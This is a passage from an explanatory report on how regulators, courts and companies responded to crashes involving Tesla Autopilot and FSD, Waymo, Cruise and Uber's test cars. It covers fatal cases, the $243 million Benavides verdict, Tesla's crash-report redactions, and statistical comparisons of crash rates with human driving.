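The state can also respond in smaller steps. It restricted Waymo only on freeways, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* describes 2026 rules that let officials keep driverless cars out of an emergency area. Police can now issue citations for driverless cars' traffic violations. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman said that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but a record of violations might motivate it to improve. A permit restriction is harder to ignore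 because the company loses business until the DMV lifts it.

Regulators do not always coordinate their decisions. On August 14, 2026, between Waymo's two freeway pauses, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a filing that Waymo first submitted in January. The commission oversees passenger service, so a company can win its approval shortly before the DMV restricts where its cars may drive.

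On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which it designed without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and Tesla had told NHTSA that the Cybercab met all that applied. The same day, the agency opened a review of the evidence for that claim (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In particular, it will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to a car without manual controls. The agency estimated that the review covered 1,000 vehicles.

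According to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026), NHTSA was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout a day after the launch. Neither this review nor NHTSA's open investigations of FSD for crashes in poor visibility and for traffic violations prevented Tesla from carrying passengers. Because no driver is aboard, Tesla will have to answer for the Cybercab's errors, as Waymo does for its own cars' errors.

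### Testing the explanations

In March 2018, Walter Huang died in his Tesla in Mountain View five days after an Uber test car killed Herzberg in Tempe. In both cases the software made an error, the person who was supposed to correct it was distracted, and the NTSB criticized the company for failing to keep that person attentive. Uber took its cars off public roads for nine months, while Autopilot stayed in use.

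A company's responsibility for the driving seems to matter more than whether somebody is sitting behind the wheel. Investigators and prosecutors did blame Vasquez, so the absence of a driver to blame cannot explain the difference. But she was Uber's employee, and the company had chosen her, trained her and decided that she would work alone. It could not treat her inattention as a customer's misuse of its product. Tesla could make that argument about Huang, and carmakers still make it when courts consider who is liable for a Level 2 crash.

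FSD stayed on the road after a Tesla using it killed a pedestrian in November 2023, and so did BlueCruise after it was involved in the deaths of three people in other cars. The different outcomes after Herzberg's and Huang's deaths are therefore probably not explained by the fact that she was a bystander and he had chosen to use Autopilot.

Concealment did not cause the other two halts. Uber gave the NTSB detailed recordings, and the DMV based its freeway order on Waymo's driving. Poor disclosure is also not enough to stop a program. NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported crashes months late, but FSD stayed on the road. It is hard to tell how much the omission mattered even in Cruise's case. The DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash, but for much of that time it had not understood that the car had dragged anyone, so the delay does not show that it objected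 mainly to the company's silence.

The DMV suspended Cruise on two grounds, the danger of its cars and its failure to disclose, and the first could have justified the order by itself. Distrust probably made the order broader. Cruise lost all driverless driving in the state, including tests, while Waymo lost only freeway driving. But the type of fault may also explain the difference in scope, because a Cruise car could misjudge a collision on any street, and Waymo's work-zone incidents had happened on freeways.

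Publicity clearly influenced events, but it gives officials a reason to act quickly only if they have the power to do so. Cruise counted 165 news items about the crash, and a video of the Waymo car near the highway patrol spread widely online. Joshua Brown's death in 2016 also made national news, but Tesla changed its software without withdrawing it.

A robotaxi company can halt its service more easily than Tesla can disable Autopilot, because its fleet is smaller and it owns the cars. It can recall them to their depots, and its customers lose only a ride. Tesla could also switch off Autopilot remotely, as it did with emergency braking on some cars in October 2021, but about two million owners would lose a feature that came with their cars, and some would demand their money back. Waymo had more than four times as many cars as Cruise had recalled and still suspended freeway rides nationwide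 within days, which suggests that ownership matters more than fleet size.

Permits best explain why California acted so quickly and firmly against Cruise and Waymo, but they do not explain every halt. Uber stopped its tests a week before Arizona acted, and Cruise and Waymo both stopped cars in states that had not ordered them to. The companies may have feared further action by regulators, but fear of another crash is a more plausible reason. A company that operates its own cars cannot easily argue that a fault in California is harmless in Arizona.

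These factors account for the halts, but the owners' finances probably determined whether the programs continued. Uber had repaired its software and resumed testing before it sold the unit. GM funded Cruise for 14 months after the crash, then gave up on it while it was still far from covering its costs. Alphabet has continued to fund Waymo through repeated recalls. Two closures are too few to measure how much the crashes contributed, since both owners had other reasons to save money. But a long halt makes an unprofitable program look worse, because most expenses continue while the program earns no fares.

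If a Cybercab seriously injures someone in Austin, Tesla's response will help distinguish between these explanations. Tesla has a large, established car business, it will be responsible for the driving, and California's DMV will have no authority in Texas. If Tesla stops the service nationwide without being ordered to, that would be further evidence that responsibility for the driving matters even when no permit is at stake.

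### What a halt does to learning

Supporters of iterative deployment can object that halts are wasteful. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles, and the October crash was the first in which one had injured a pedestrian. Because GM closed the program, nobody could find out whether the new managers' changes would have worked on the road. Passengers who lose robotaxi rides may switch to human drivers, who have more injury crashes per mile if Waymo's published comparisons are right. If one bad crash can end a company's business, its staff also have a strong reason to describe crashes as favorably as they can.

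The objection is weaker for the faults that caused the halts. Both companies had detailed recordings and could work on fixes while their cars were parked. Cruise had an update within about a month, and Uber ran its simulation on software from six months after the crash. More driving on public roads would have taught them little about why those crashes happened.

Test driving is useful again once engineers have a correction to check for side effects. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but it had tested that change only at 25 mph or less. A complete ban would have prevented this test, and a quick return to 45 mph would have exposed the public to an unproven change.

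A partial halt avoids some of that conflict. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with trained specialists aboard, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Engineers can still see how the software responds to real closures, and a specialist can take over before the car reaches a work crew. The Tempe crash showed that this protection depends on how well the company supervises its specialists.

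Restarting too early is also dangerous. Waymo's first pause and recall did not prevent similar incidents five months later, which put construction workers at risk. The company had more experience than almost anyone else in the industry, complete control of its cars and immediate access to their data, yet it returned to freeways with a correction that failed.

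## Who was killed and injured, and who paid

The construction workers on US 101 had no say in when Waymo returned to freeways. People around a Level 2 car similarly have no say in whether its driver uses the software. The driver has chosen to use it and can switch it off, but a motorcyclist in the next lane usually can't tell that it is on.

### Deaths by type of person

NHTSA reviewed 956 Autopilot crashes but did not say how many of the dead were inside the Tesla and how many were outside it. The table gives a partial count from individual cases, covering 22 people who died in 19 US crashes involving Tesla's systems or Ford's BlueCruise. Nine of the crashes come from Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, an investigation that the news site began in September 2026. Another killed Jeffrey Nissen Jr., a 28-year-old motorcyclist, in April 2024 and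 is the subject of a lawsuit, according to Rallies' *Tesla Faces Wrongful Death Suit After Autopilot Kills Motorcyclist in April 2024*.

| Person killed | Deaths | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of the car with the software | 9 | Williston, Mountain View, Delray Beach, Warrenton, Clute, Lake Mary, Mesa, Vinemont, Pattonsburg |
| Passenger in that car | 2 | Batavia, Upper Marlboro |
| Person in another car | 5 | San Antonio, Philadelphia (two), Buena Vista, Vineland |
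| Person on a motorcycle | 4 | Moraine, Upper Marlboro (two), the Nissen case |
| Person on foot | 2 | Key Largo, the November 2023 FSD crash in poor visibility |
| Roadside worker | 0 | None in these cases |

(The first row includes a woman in Vinemont, Alabama, who was apparently driving with her infant daughter in the car.)

Drivers of cars with the software have not been the only people at risk. Half of the 22 people killed were outside the car that had the software, and only nine were driving it. These proportions may not hold for all fatal crashes, because federal investigators choose which crashes to study, and Electrek can match a report to a crash only if the local press covered it. Cars without any driver assistance also kill people outside them, so the split is not evidence that the software is especially dangerous to bystanders.

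The zero for roadside workers is not reassuring either, because NHTSA's casualty totals for crashes at emergency scenes do not separate police officers and firefighters from people in the cars. Injuries are even harder to count. NHTSA recorded 101 in the 446 crashes it studied in detail, but gave no separate figure for the 510 it reviewed more quickly.

### Why the totals differ

NHTSA reviewed 29 fatal crashes and excluded 16, leaving 13 in which 14 people died. In seven of the excluded crashes, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. Another vehicle was at fault in four. Four more had too little information, and one involved the test version of FSD. NHTSA did not clear the software in those last five, so 13 is better understood as a minimum.

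The reports that companies file under the Standing General Order give a much higher figure, listing 57 deaths for Tesla by June 2026. That count is from a tally by Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, as relayed in *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs*, a blog post by the vendor Basenor. The tally covers a later period than NHTSA's review and includes any fatal crash in which the system had been on during the 30 seconds before the crash, whoever caused it. Most of the reports list the severity of injuries as unknown, so the true number of deaths could be higher.

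Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla crash reports for July 2026, up from 135 in March. Four of the July crashes were fatal, killing seven people. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Customers may also have driven more miles with the software on, so the rising count does not by itself mean the software is getting worse.

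Two of Electrek's cases show how little the word "engaged" can tell us about the cause of a crash. In Lake Mary, Florida, a truck ran into the back of a Model 3 stopped in a lane of Interstate 4, and the man in the Tesla died. Weeks later, another Model 3 was stopped on a highway in Mesa, Arizona, at 3 a.m. when a vehicle hit it from behind and killed the Tesla's driver. Tesla reported both times that driver assistance was engaged, at 0 mph. Tesla designed Autopilot to stop in its lane if the driver ignores its warnings, so the software may have been responding as intended to someone who was asleep or ill. It may instead have braked for no reason, but either way the car ended up in a very dangerous place.

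Other crashes are never counted. Tesla receives data mostly from crashes that set off an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or a hood device that protects pedestrians, and NHTSA found that only 18 percent of crashes reported to police set off an air bag. The agency found Autopilot crashes that did not show up in the data Tesla received from its cars. Senator Markey's office pointed out that the worst crashes can also destroy the equipment that sends the data.

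### Key Largo, Florida, April 2019

On the night of April 25, 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a Chevrolet Tahoe parked off Card Sound Road in Key Largo. The road ends there in a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. George McGee's Tesla Model S went straight through the junction at about 62 mph and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

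Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed on much of what happened, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or sound an alarm. Autopilot shut itself off and displayed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact.

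McGee accepted that he should have been watching. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He also said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla replied that its emergency braking was for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary one. But in September 2016, Musk had said of the new radar braking that "it actually doesn't matter what the object is".

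The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic braking. Tesla pointed out that people use phones in all kinds of cars and drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign. Missy Cummings, the George Mason University engineer and an expert witness for the plaintiffs, conceded she could not know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot.

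McGee's earlier driving is more troubling for the idea that companies learn from use. In three months of owning the car, he had lost Autopilot 23 times for ignoring its warnings. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn it on again. On his last trip he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from a second lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. It introduced week-long suspensions in the December 2023 recall, more than four and a half years after the crash. Cummings thought these would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash and so prevented it.

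### Upper Marlboro, Maryland, July 2026

At about 12:45 a.m. on July 12, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 turned left across Route 301 near Upper Marlboro, Maryland, in front of a Harley-Davidson that had the right of way. The motorcycle hit the Tesla's passenger side. Three people died: the motorcycle's rider, Matthew Vowell, 48; his passenger, Krystal Vowell, 47; and Adriana Maxwell, 22, who was in the back of the Tesla. Police believe Maxwell was a rideshare passenger, according to 977 The Bay's *Maryland State Police Investigating Triple Fatal Crash in Prince George’s County*. They also believe a third vehicle hit Krystal Vowell after the first collision and drove away.

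Lambert found that Tesla had reported that its driver assistance was engaged and that the car was turning left at 20 mph. Autopilot doesn't make turns at junctions, so the system was more likely FSD. But Tesla withheld the software version and its account of the crash. Outsiders don't know whether the cameras detected the motorcycle, whether the software or the driver started the turn, or whether the driver tried to stop it.

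The road may have contributed too. WTOP News' *Sunday crash that killed 3 fuels more calls for fixes* (2026) reported that neighbors were already asking for changes at the junction. Tesla may be able to correct the fault across its fleet if FSD misjudged the motorcycle's approach, but a different remedy is needed if the driver overrode the software or the junction is hard for anyone to judge.

### What drivers agreed to, and what others could not

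Tesla owners had to enable Autopilot's steering function and accept its warnings before using it. Drivers in the FSD early-access program had joined a test of unfinished software and could leave. Both groups supplied driving data that helped Tesla improve its products.

This was consent of a sort, but its value depends on what drivers believed. McGee knew he was responsible for the driving but still expected the car to protect him. Before he bought it, Tesla had claimed in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. In a large fleet, that share would be many people.

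Some Tesla buyers have brought a class action saying the company misled them with its promises of self-driving. Tesla argues that there is no proof they all saw the statement at issue (Law360, *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of cars built from 2019 to 2023 lacked the hardware to drive without supervision (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive*, 2026). Some of their owners had paid thousands of dollars for that ability.

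Benavides Leon and Angulo had received no promises from Tesla and accepted no terms, which weakened their side's legal position. According to the defense law firm WSHB, the judge dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot because the company owed them no direct duty. The plaintiffs could still argue that the car was defective. Passengers fall between drivers and bystanders, since they choose to get in but may not know whether the driver or the software is driving.

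Researchers who test a drug on people must normally explain the risks, get each participant's agreement and let anyone leave the trial. An independent board reviews the plan first. In some emergency trials where patients cannot agree, US rules call for other protections, including consultation with the community, an independent committee to monitor the data, and publication of the results. These rules do not generally cover a carmaker improving its product, even if it learns from crashes on public roads.

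Getting consent from everyone on the road would be impossible, and defenders of the carmakers can reply that all new cars expose the public to some risk. Nobody asks pedestrians to approve a new braking system or a newly licensed driver, and bystanders also benefit if the software prevents crashes. These are good arguments against requiring individual consent, but weaker ones against requiring the protections used in emergency trials, because outside review and published results don't need every road user's agreement. Level 2 systems in the United States get no outside review before release, and much of what companies report about crashes stays confidential.

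### Prosecutions, settlements and the Benavides verdict

Most criminal cases have been against individual drivers. Prosecutors charged Uber's safety driver but not Uber, and prosecutors in Philadelphia charged the woman using BlueCruise. Police in Maryland will send their findings on the Upper Marlboro crash to the local prosecutor. Prosecutors in Illinois are reviewing a Batavia crash in which a Tesla turned left into the path of a pickup truck, killing Maggie Espinosa, a 37-year-old passenger.

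Civil courts can divide responsibility. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Benavides case was the first such trial with a victim from outside the car. Tesla could still blame McGee, the driver, but that gave the jury no reason to deny the victims compensation.

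Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

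Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, filed a brief on Tesla's side with other groups on July 9 and lists the case as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. No decision appears to have followed by early December. The briefs ask for very different reductions:

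| Possible result | Approximate amount Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| The court upholds the verdict | $243 million |
| It limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, the states' last resort | $170 million |
| It limits them to the same amount as the compensation | $85 million |
| It removes them entirely | $43 million |
| It enters judgment for Tesla | Nothing |

(The two middle figures are calculated from the jury's awards, and all five leave out interest and legal costs.)

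The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, wants the court to remove the punitive damages or at least apply the one-to-one limit. It argues that Autopilot met industry standards, that McGee bore most of the blame and that large awards discourage safety technology. It also argues that Tesla did not act recklessly, because the company continually refined its warnings and used safety data. Florida's Supreme Court once rejected punitive damages against Chrysler partly because the company had tested and modified its car.

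This argument makes iterative deployment a legal defense. It has some merit, because a company that fears punishment for every imperfect version may stop making improvements. But if a court gives credit for updates without asking whether they worked, a company can get it for changes that achieve little. McGee's 23 lockouts are a reason to doubt that the warnings Tesla had by 2019 were adequate for a driver like him.

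Since the verdict, Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits, including one over a teenager's death in California, Electrek reported. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but it keeps the evidence from being tested at a public trial. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

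### What Tesla's redactions hide

In almost every Level 2 crash report, Tesla withholds its account of the crash, the software version and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. According to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crash Data*, Lambert found that Tesla had labelled the account confidential in all but two of 3,953 reports. Electrek found that General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs.

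Electrek's reporters work from the unredacted details, including the city, month, car model and time. They convert the time to the local time zone, compare the details with police statements and news stories, and check that no other crash fits. For a motorcyclist's death in Moraine, Ohio, Electrek matched a federal record time of about 8:09 p.m. with a police time of about 8:15. The Batavia match is less certain because the recorded time is in the morning and police put the crash at about 4:19 p.m., which Electrek disclosed. The site campaigns against the redactions and often criticizes Tesla, but readers can check its matches against public records.

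The press had covered all nine crashes on Electrek's list as ordinary accidents. In August 2026, for example, a Model Y crossed the median of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed Phillip Eastman, 68, who was in an oncoming SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026) found, in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, that Tesla had told NHTSA driver assistance was engaged. Both statements can be true, particularly if the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, a pattern NHTSA found in 111 earlier crashes.

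Tesla claims that its redactions protect confidential business information and that disclosure would harm it financially. A short description of a crash reveals much less than a full data log, which might help rivals. In May 2026 Tesla published its accounts of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported by then, and most showed that the software was not at fault, according to Electrek. Disclosure can help the company, and Tesla has not publicly explained why similar accounts of Level 2 crashes would do more harm.

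Without Tesla's accounts, outside engineers cannot tell whether two left-turn crashes had the same cause, and families may not even know whether the driver was conscious. In Clute, Texas, police thought that Steven Alvarez, 23, might have had a medical emergency before his Model 3 left the road. Tesla recorded driver assistance as engaged at 104 mph. The company's video and driver-monitoring records might show whether he was conscious, and Electrek has argued that only Tesla can reconcile its record with the police account.

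A family that sues can demand such records, but it has to know they exist, and even then it may not get them. In October 2025 the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reported. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher had recovered it.

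## Whether the systems became measurably safer

A count of the people killed and injured leaves out anyone the software saved. If driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes, withholding it would also lead to deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. To judge the software's safety, outsiders need to know how often cars crash per mile with it on, how often they would have crashed without it, and whether the crash rate falls from one version to the next.

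### The argument that delay costs lives

At a symposium in 2016, Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, from the policy research organization RAND, describes how the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer that question in 2017 by modelling road deaths under different release rules. One rule allowed self-driving cars to be sold once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The others required them to be 75 or 90 percent safer.

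The researchers compared 500 scenarios, which varied in when autonomous cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly the cars improved. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions over 15 years. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

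A 10 percent advantage does not produce such totals by itself. If cars with that advantage did a tenth of all driving, they would save about 350 lives a year at the death toll Rosekind cited. The larger totals depend on the cars becoming more common and much safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* assumes that the cars improve faster if they are deployed sooner. This is the central claim of iterative deployment, so the model can show what follows if the claim is true but can't be evidence for it.

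The model also starts with cars that are already safer than human drivers, so it does not justify releasing a system that is more dangerous than human driving, or one whose safety nobody has established. The cars in the model drive themselves, whereas the safety of a Level 2 car depends on both its software and a driver who may have stopped watching the road.

### How many miles a comparison of deaths requires

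In 2016, RAND explained why test driving is a hard way to establish how safe such a car is. Crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, but Americans drive nearly three trillion miles in that time. The death rate in 2013 was about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a test fleet could drive a very long way without a death and still be no safer than human drivers.

Suppose a fleet's true death rate equals the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently, the probability of seeing none is *e* to the power of minus the expected number of deaths. This probability falls to 5 percent when the expected number is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, which corresponds to about 275 million miles (3.0 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A fleet that drives this far without a death has shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no worse than the human rate.

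To show that they are as safe as human drivers, self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need about 12.5 years to do this, according to a passage from a RAND report that Smith (2018) quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. That correction lowers the human rate by about 8 percent and raises the 275 million miles to roughly 300 million.

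Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take five billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement. The paper argues that the statistics behind such estimates are inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with ten fatal crashes or fewer. But by RAND's approach, showing a 10 percent improvement would take more than 20 billion miles, over which a fleet would have some 200 deaths. Before letting a car on the road, a regulator could not confirm by counting deaths that it met RAND's early-release standard. The regulator would have to rely on simulations, track tests or less serious crashes.

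FSD has driven enough miles for at least the simpler comparison, between its death rate and the national one. At the national rate, ten billion miles of driving would produce about 109 deaths. But Tesla's safety report counts major collisions, not deaths, and its public crash reports seldom show whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot. Even with a count of FSD deaths, the national rate would be a poor standard because it includes motorcycles, old cars and roads where people rarely use FSD.

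### Tesla's comparison with the average American car

In 2017, NHTSA published an early official estimate of Autopilot's benefit, a disputed fall in crashes of almost 40 percent. Even if the figure was right, it compared cars before and after Tesla installed the steering function, not miles driven with the function on and off. The comparison also requires complete mileage for both periods, because missing miles from before installation would make the earlier crash rate look too high and the improvement too large.

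Tesla has since published much more favorable figures. In February 2026 it reported 830 major collisions with FSD over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. A major collision is one that sets off an air bag or another restraint that works only once. Internet Info Agency (2026) gave Tesla's rates for comparison:

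| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.18 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 860,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

(Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings.)

By these figures, a Tesla using FSD goes eight times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. But the larger part of that advantage does not come from FSD, because a manually driven Tesla with active safety features already goes 3.3 times as far as the average vehicle, and FSD multiplies that distance by only 2.4.

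Much of Tesla's reported safety advantage may not be real. A Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026) found that Tesla had compared its own air-bag crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an air bag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid an earlier version of the comparison using air-bag crashes for both groups. Tesla had claimed that its cars went ten times as far between crashes with FSD or Autopilot on. Benedetti found that they went about three times as far, and he warned that because of other flaws in the comparison, even this did not show that FSD was three times safer.

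The average Tesla is also newer, at 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for the average American vehicle, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Philip Koopman told Reuters that Tesla's comparison was like boasting that a jet is faster than a Second World War bomber.

Tesla defends its baseline by saying that tow-away crashes are the closest match in severity among the federal sources it considered. Another source consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and a third covers only fatal crashes. This explains why Tesla chose the tow-away database, but not why it used every crash in it, since Reuters found that the data identify crashes in which air bags deployed. Tesla also admits that the federal figures have no suitable split between highways and other roads, so it used the proportions from its own manually driven cars.

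The gaps in Tesla's crash data affect these rates too. NHTSA found that the company could miss even a severe Autopilot crash if the car had no mobile signal or its antenna broke. No air bag deploys in 82 percent of police-reported crashes, and a count of major collisions leaves out most of them. These crashes are generally less severe, but they can still injure people, particularly pedestrians and cyclists.

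Tesla's figures don't form a ten-year series either. Until November 2025 the company counted Autopilot and FSD together, and then it dropped Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, from the figures. A reader who compares Tesla's older and newer reports may mistake this change of method for a change in safety.

### Comparing Teslas with other Teslas

Tesla's best evidence comes from its submission to European regulators, which compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas on the same class of road. Most of the data gaps affect both groups, so they distort this comparison less. Tesla says it spent several months checking the collision data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, including whether Tesla had correctly recorded who or what was driving. The table gives major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October of each year. The FSD figures cover only cars with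 Tesla's newer computer, and the manual figures cover cars with active safety features.

| Type of road | FSD, 2024 | FSD, 2025 | Manual, 2024 | Manual, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Main roads | 0.241 | 0.144 | 0.510 | 0.459 |
| Busy town streets | 0.672 | 0.383 | 0.775 | 0.760 |
| Residential streets | 1.039 | 0.597 | 1.021 | 0.999 |

Highways have far fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and they accounted for 63 percent of FSD miles in 2025 but only 46 percent of manual miles. Across all roads combined, FSD's crash rate was 61 percent lower than the manual rate. If FSD had kept its rate on each type of road but driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, its crash rate would still have been 48 percent lower.

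The change in FSD's collision rate from 2024 to 2025 is some of the best public evidence that the system improved. The rate fell by about 40 percent on each of the three types of non-highway road, while the rate for manual driving changed much less. On residential streets, FSD was no better than manual driving in 2024 but clearly better in 2025. However, the 2024 rate there is based on only 14 collisions. The only statistically significant fall was on busy town streets, from 53 collisions in 79 million miles to 162 in 423 million. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17 percent, which could easily be chance.

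None of this proves that the software caused the difference. Tesla cannot adjust for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of a junction, and it describes the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". A driver may switch FSD on for an easy stretch and take over where the road gets complicated, so that the most dangerous miles count as manual driving. Some crashes shortly after FSD is switched off also count as manual, because Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, not the 30 used for reports to NHTSA. FSD users may also differ from non-users, for instance in age.

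Tesla could deal with most of these problems by running an experiment. It already gives owners free trials of FSD, according to Briefly's *Tesla owners surpass 8 billion miles driven on FSD Supervised*. It could give trials to a random half of eligible owners and compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not FSD was on. Drivers' choices about where to use FSD would then no longer bias the comparison. The experiment would still measure supervised driving, so it could not show how safe the cars would be with nobody watching.

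Former employees gave Reuters a less encouraging account. Two screens in a Tesla office in Utah showed how many miles FSD drove between driver interventions, and one worker said the number "would go up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Each update made some behavior better and some worse. Major collisions could still have become less common, because most situations in which drivers intervened would not have led to one, and drivers may have been catching the mistakes. A few workers' recollections are weaker evidence than a published series would be, but Tesla has not released the numbers from those screens.

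Tesla's latest figures come from Europe. Thai (2026) reported that in July 2026 Tesla claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than with manual driving, over 65 million kilometres (about 40 million miles) in five countries. At FSD's North American rate, that distance would produce only about eight major collisions, too few to support strong conclusions about serious crashes. EVWire describes a later release covering about 70,000 customers up to August 24.

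Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several studies of Autopilot, thought FSD seemed on the surface to be "performing fairly well" when Tesla released its revised report in 2025. But he put little faith in the numbers because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. Tesla could address his doubts by giving outside researchers the crash records, but it keeps them secret.

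### Why rising crash reports prove little

The federal crash reports seem to show the opposite. The monthly totals Lambert compiled for Tesla rose 75 percent between March and July 2026, but customers were also driving much farther with the software on. By Briefly's figures, FSD mileage grew from 80 million miles in 2022 to 4.25 billion in 2025, with another billion in the first 50 days of 2026, or 20 million a day. By late April the daily figure was about 29 million.

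Nobody outside Tesla can calculate whether the crash rate fell, because the crash reports cover both Autopilot and FSD and there is no public monthly mileage for the two together. The rate fell between March and July only if their combined mileage grew by more than 75 percent. When NHTSA first released the crash data in 2022, it warned that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the distance driven. The agency turned down a request for mileage in May 2026. The next month, the Office of Senator Markey asked it to require mileage, road type and the data behind any public safety claim.

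### Waymo's mileage and the outside checks

Unlike Tesla, Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and identifies each crash in its analysis, so others can repeat the calculation with federal data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same areas, they had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The second figure works out to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

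That distance is almost the same as RAND's, but Waymo says it still can't test deaths separately. RAND assumed a fleet with no deaths and used a national death rate, whereas Waymo needs a comparison with the streets it serves.

Waymo builds its human baseline from local police records, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts injuries to anyone in a crash, whoever was at fault. When comparing all injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to allow for the 32 percent that people do not report to police. It cannot adjust for time of day, and its cities get little snow.

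Researchers at IIHS, the insurers' research group, checked Waymo's record by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had sent to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent.

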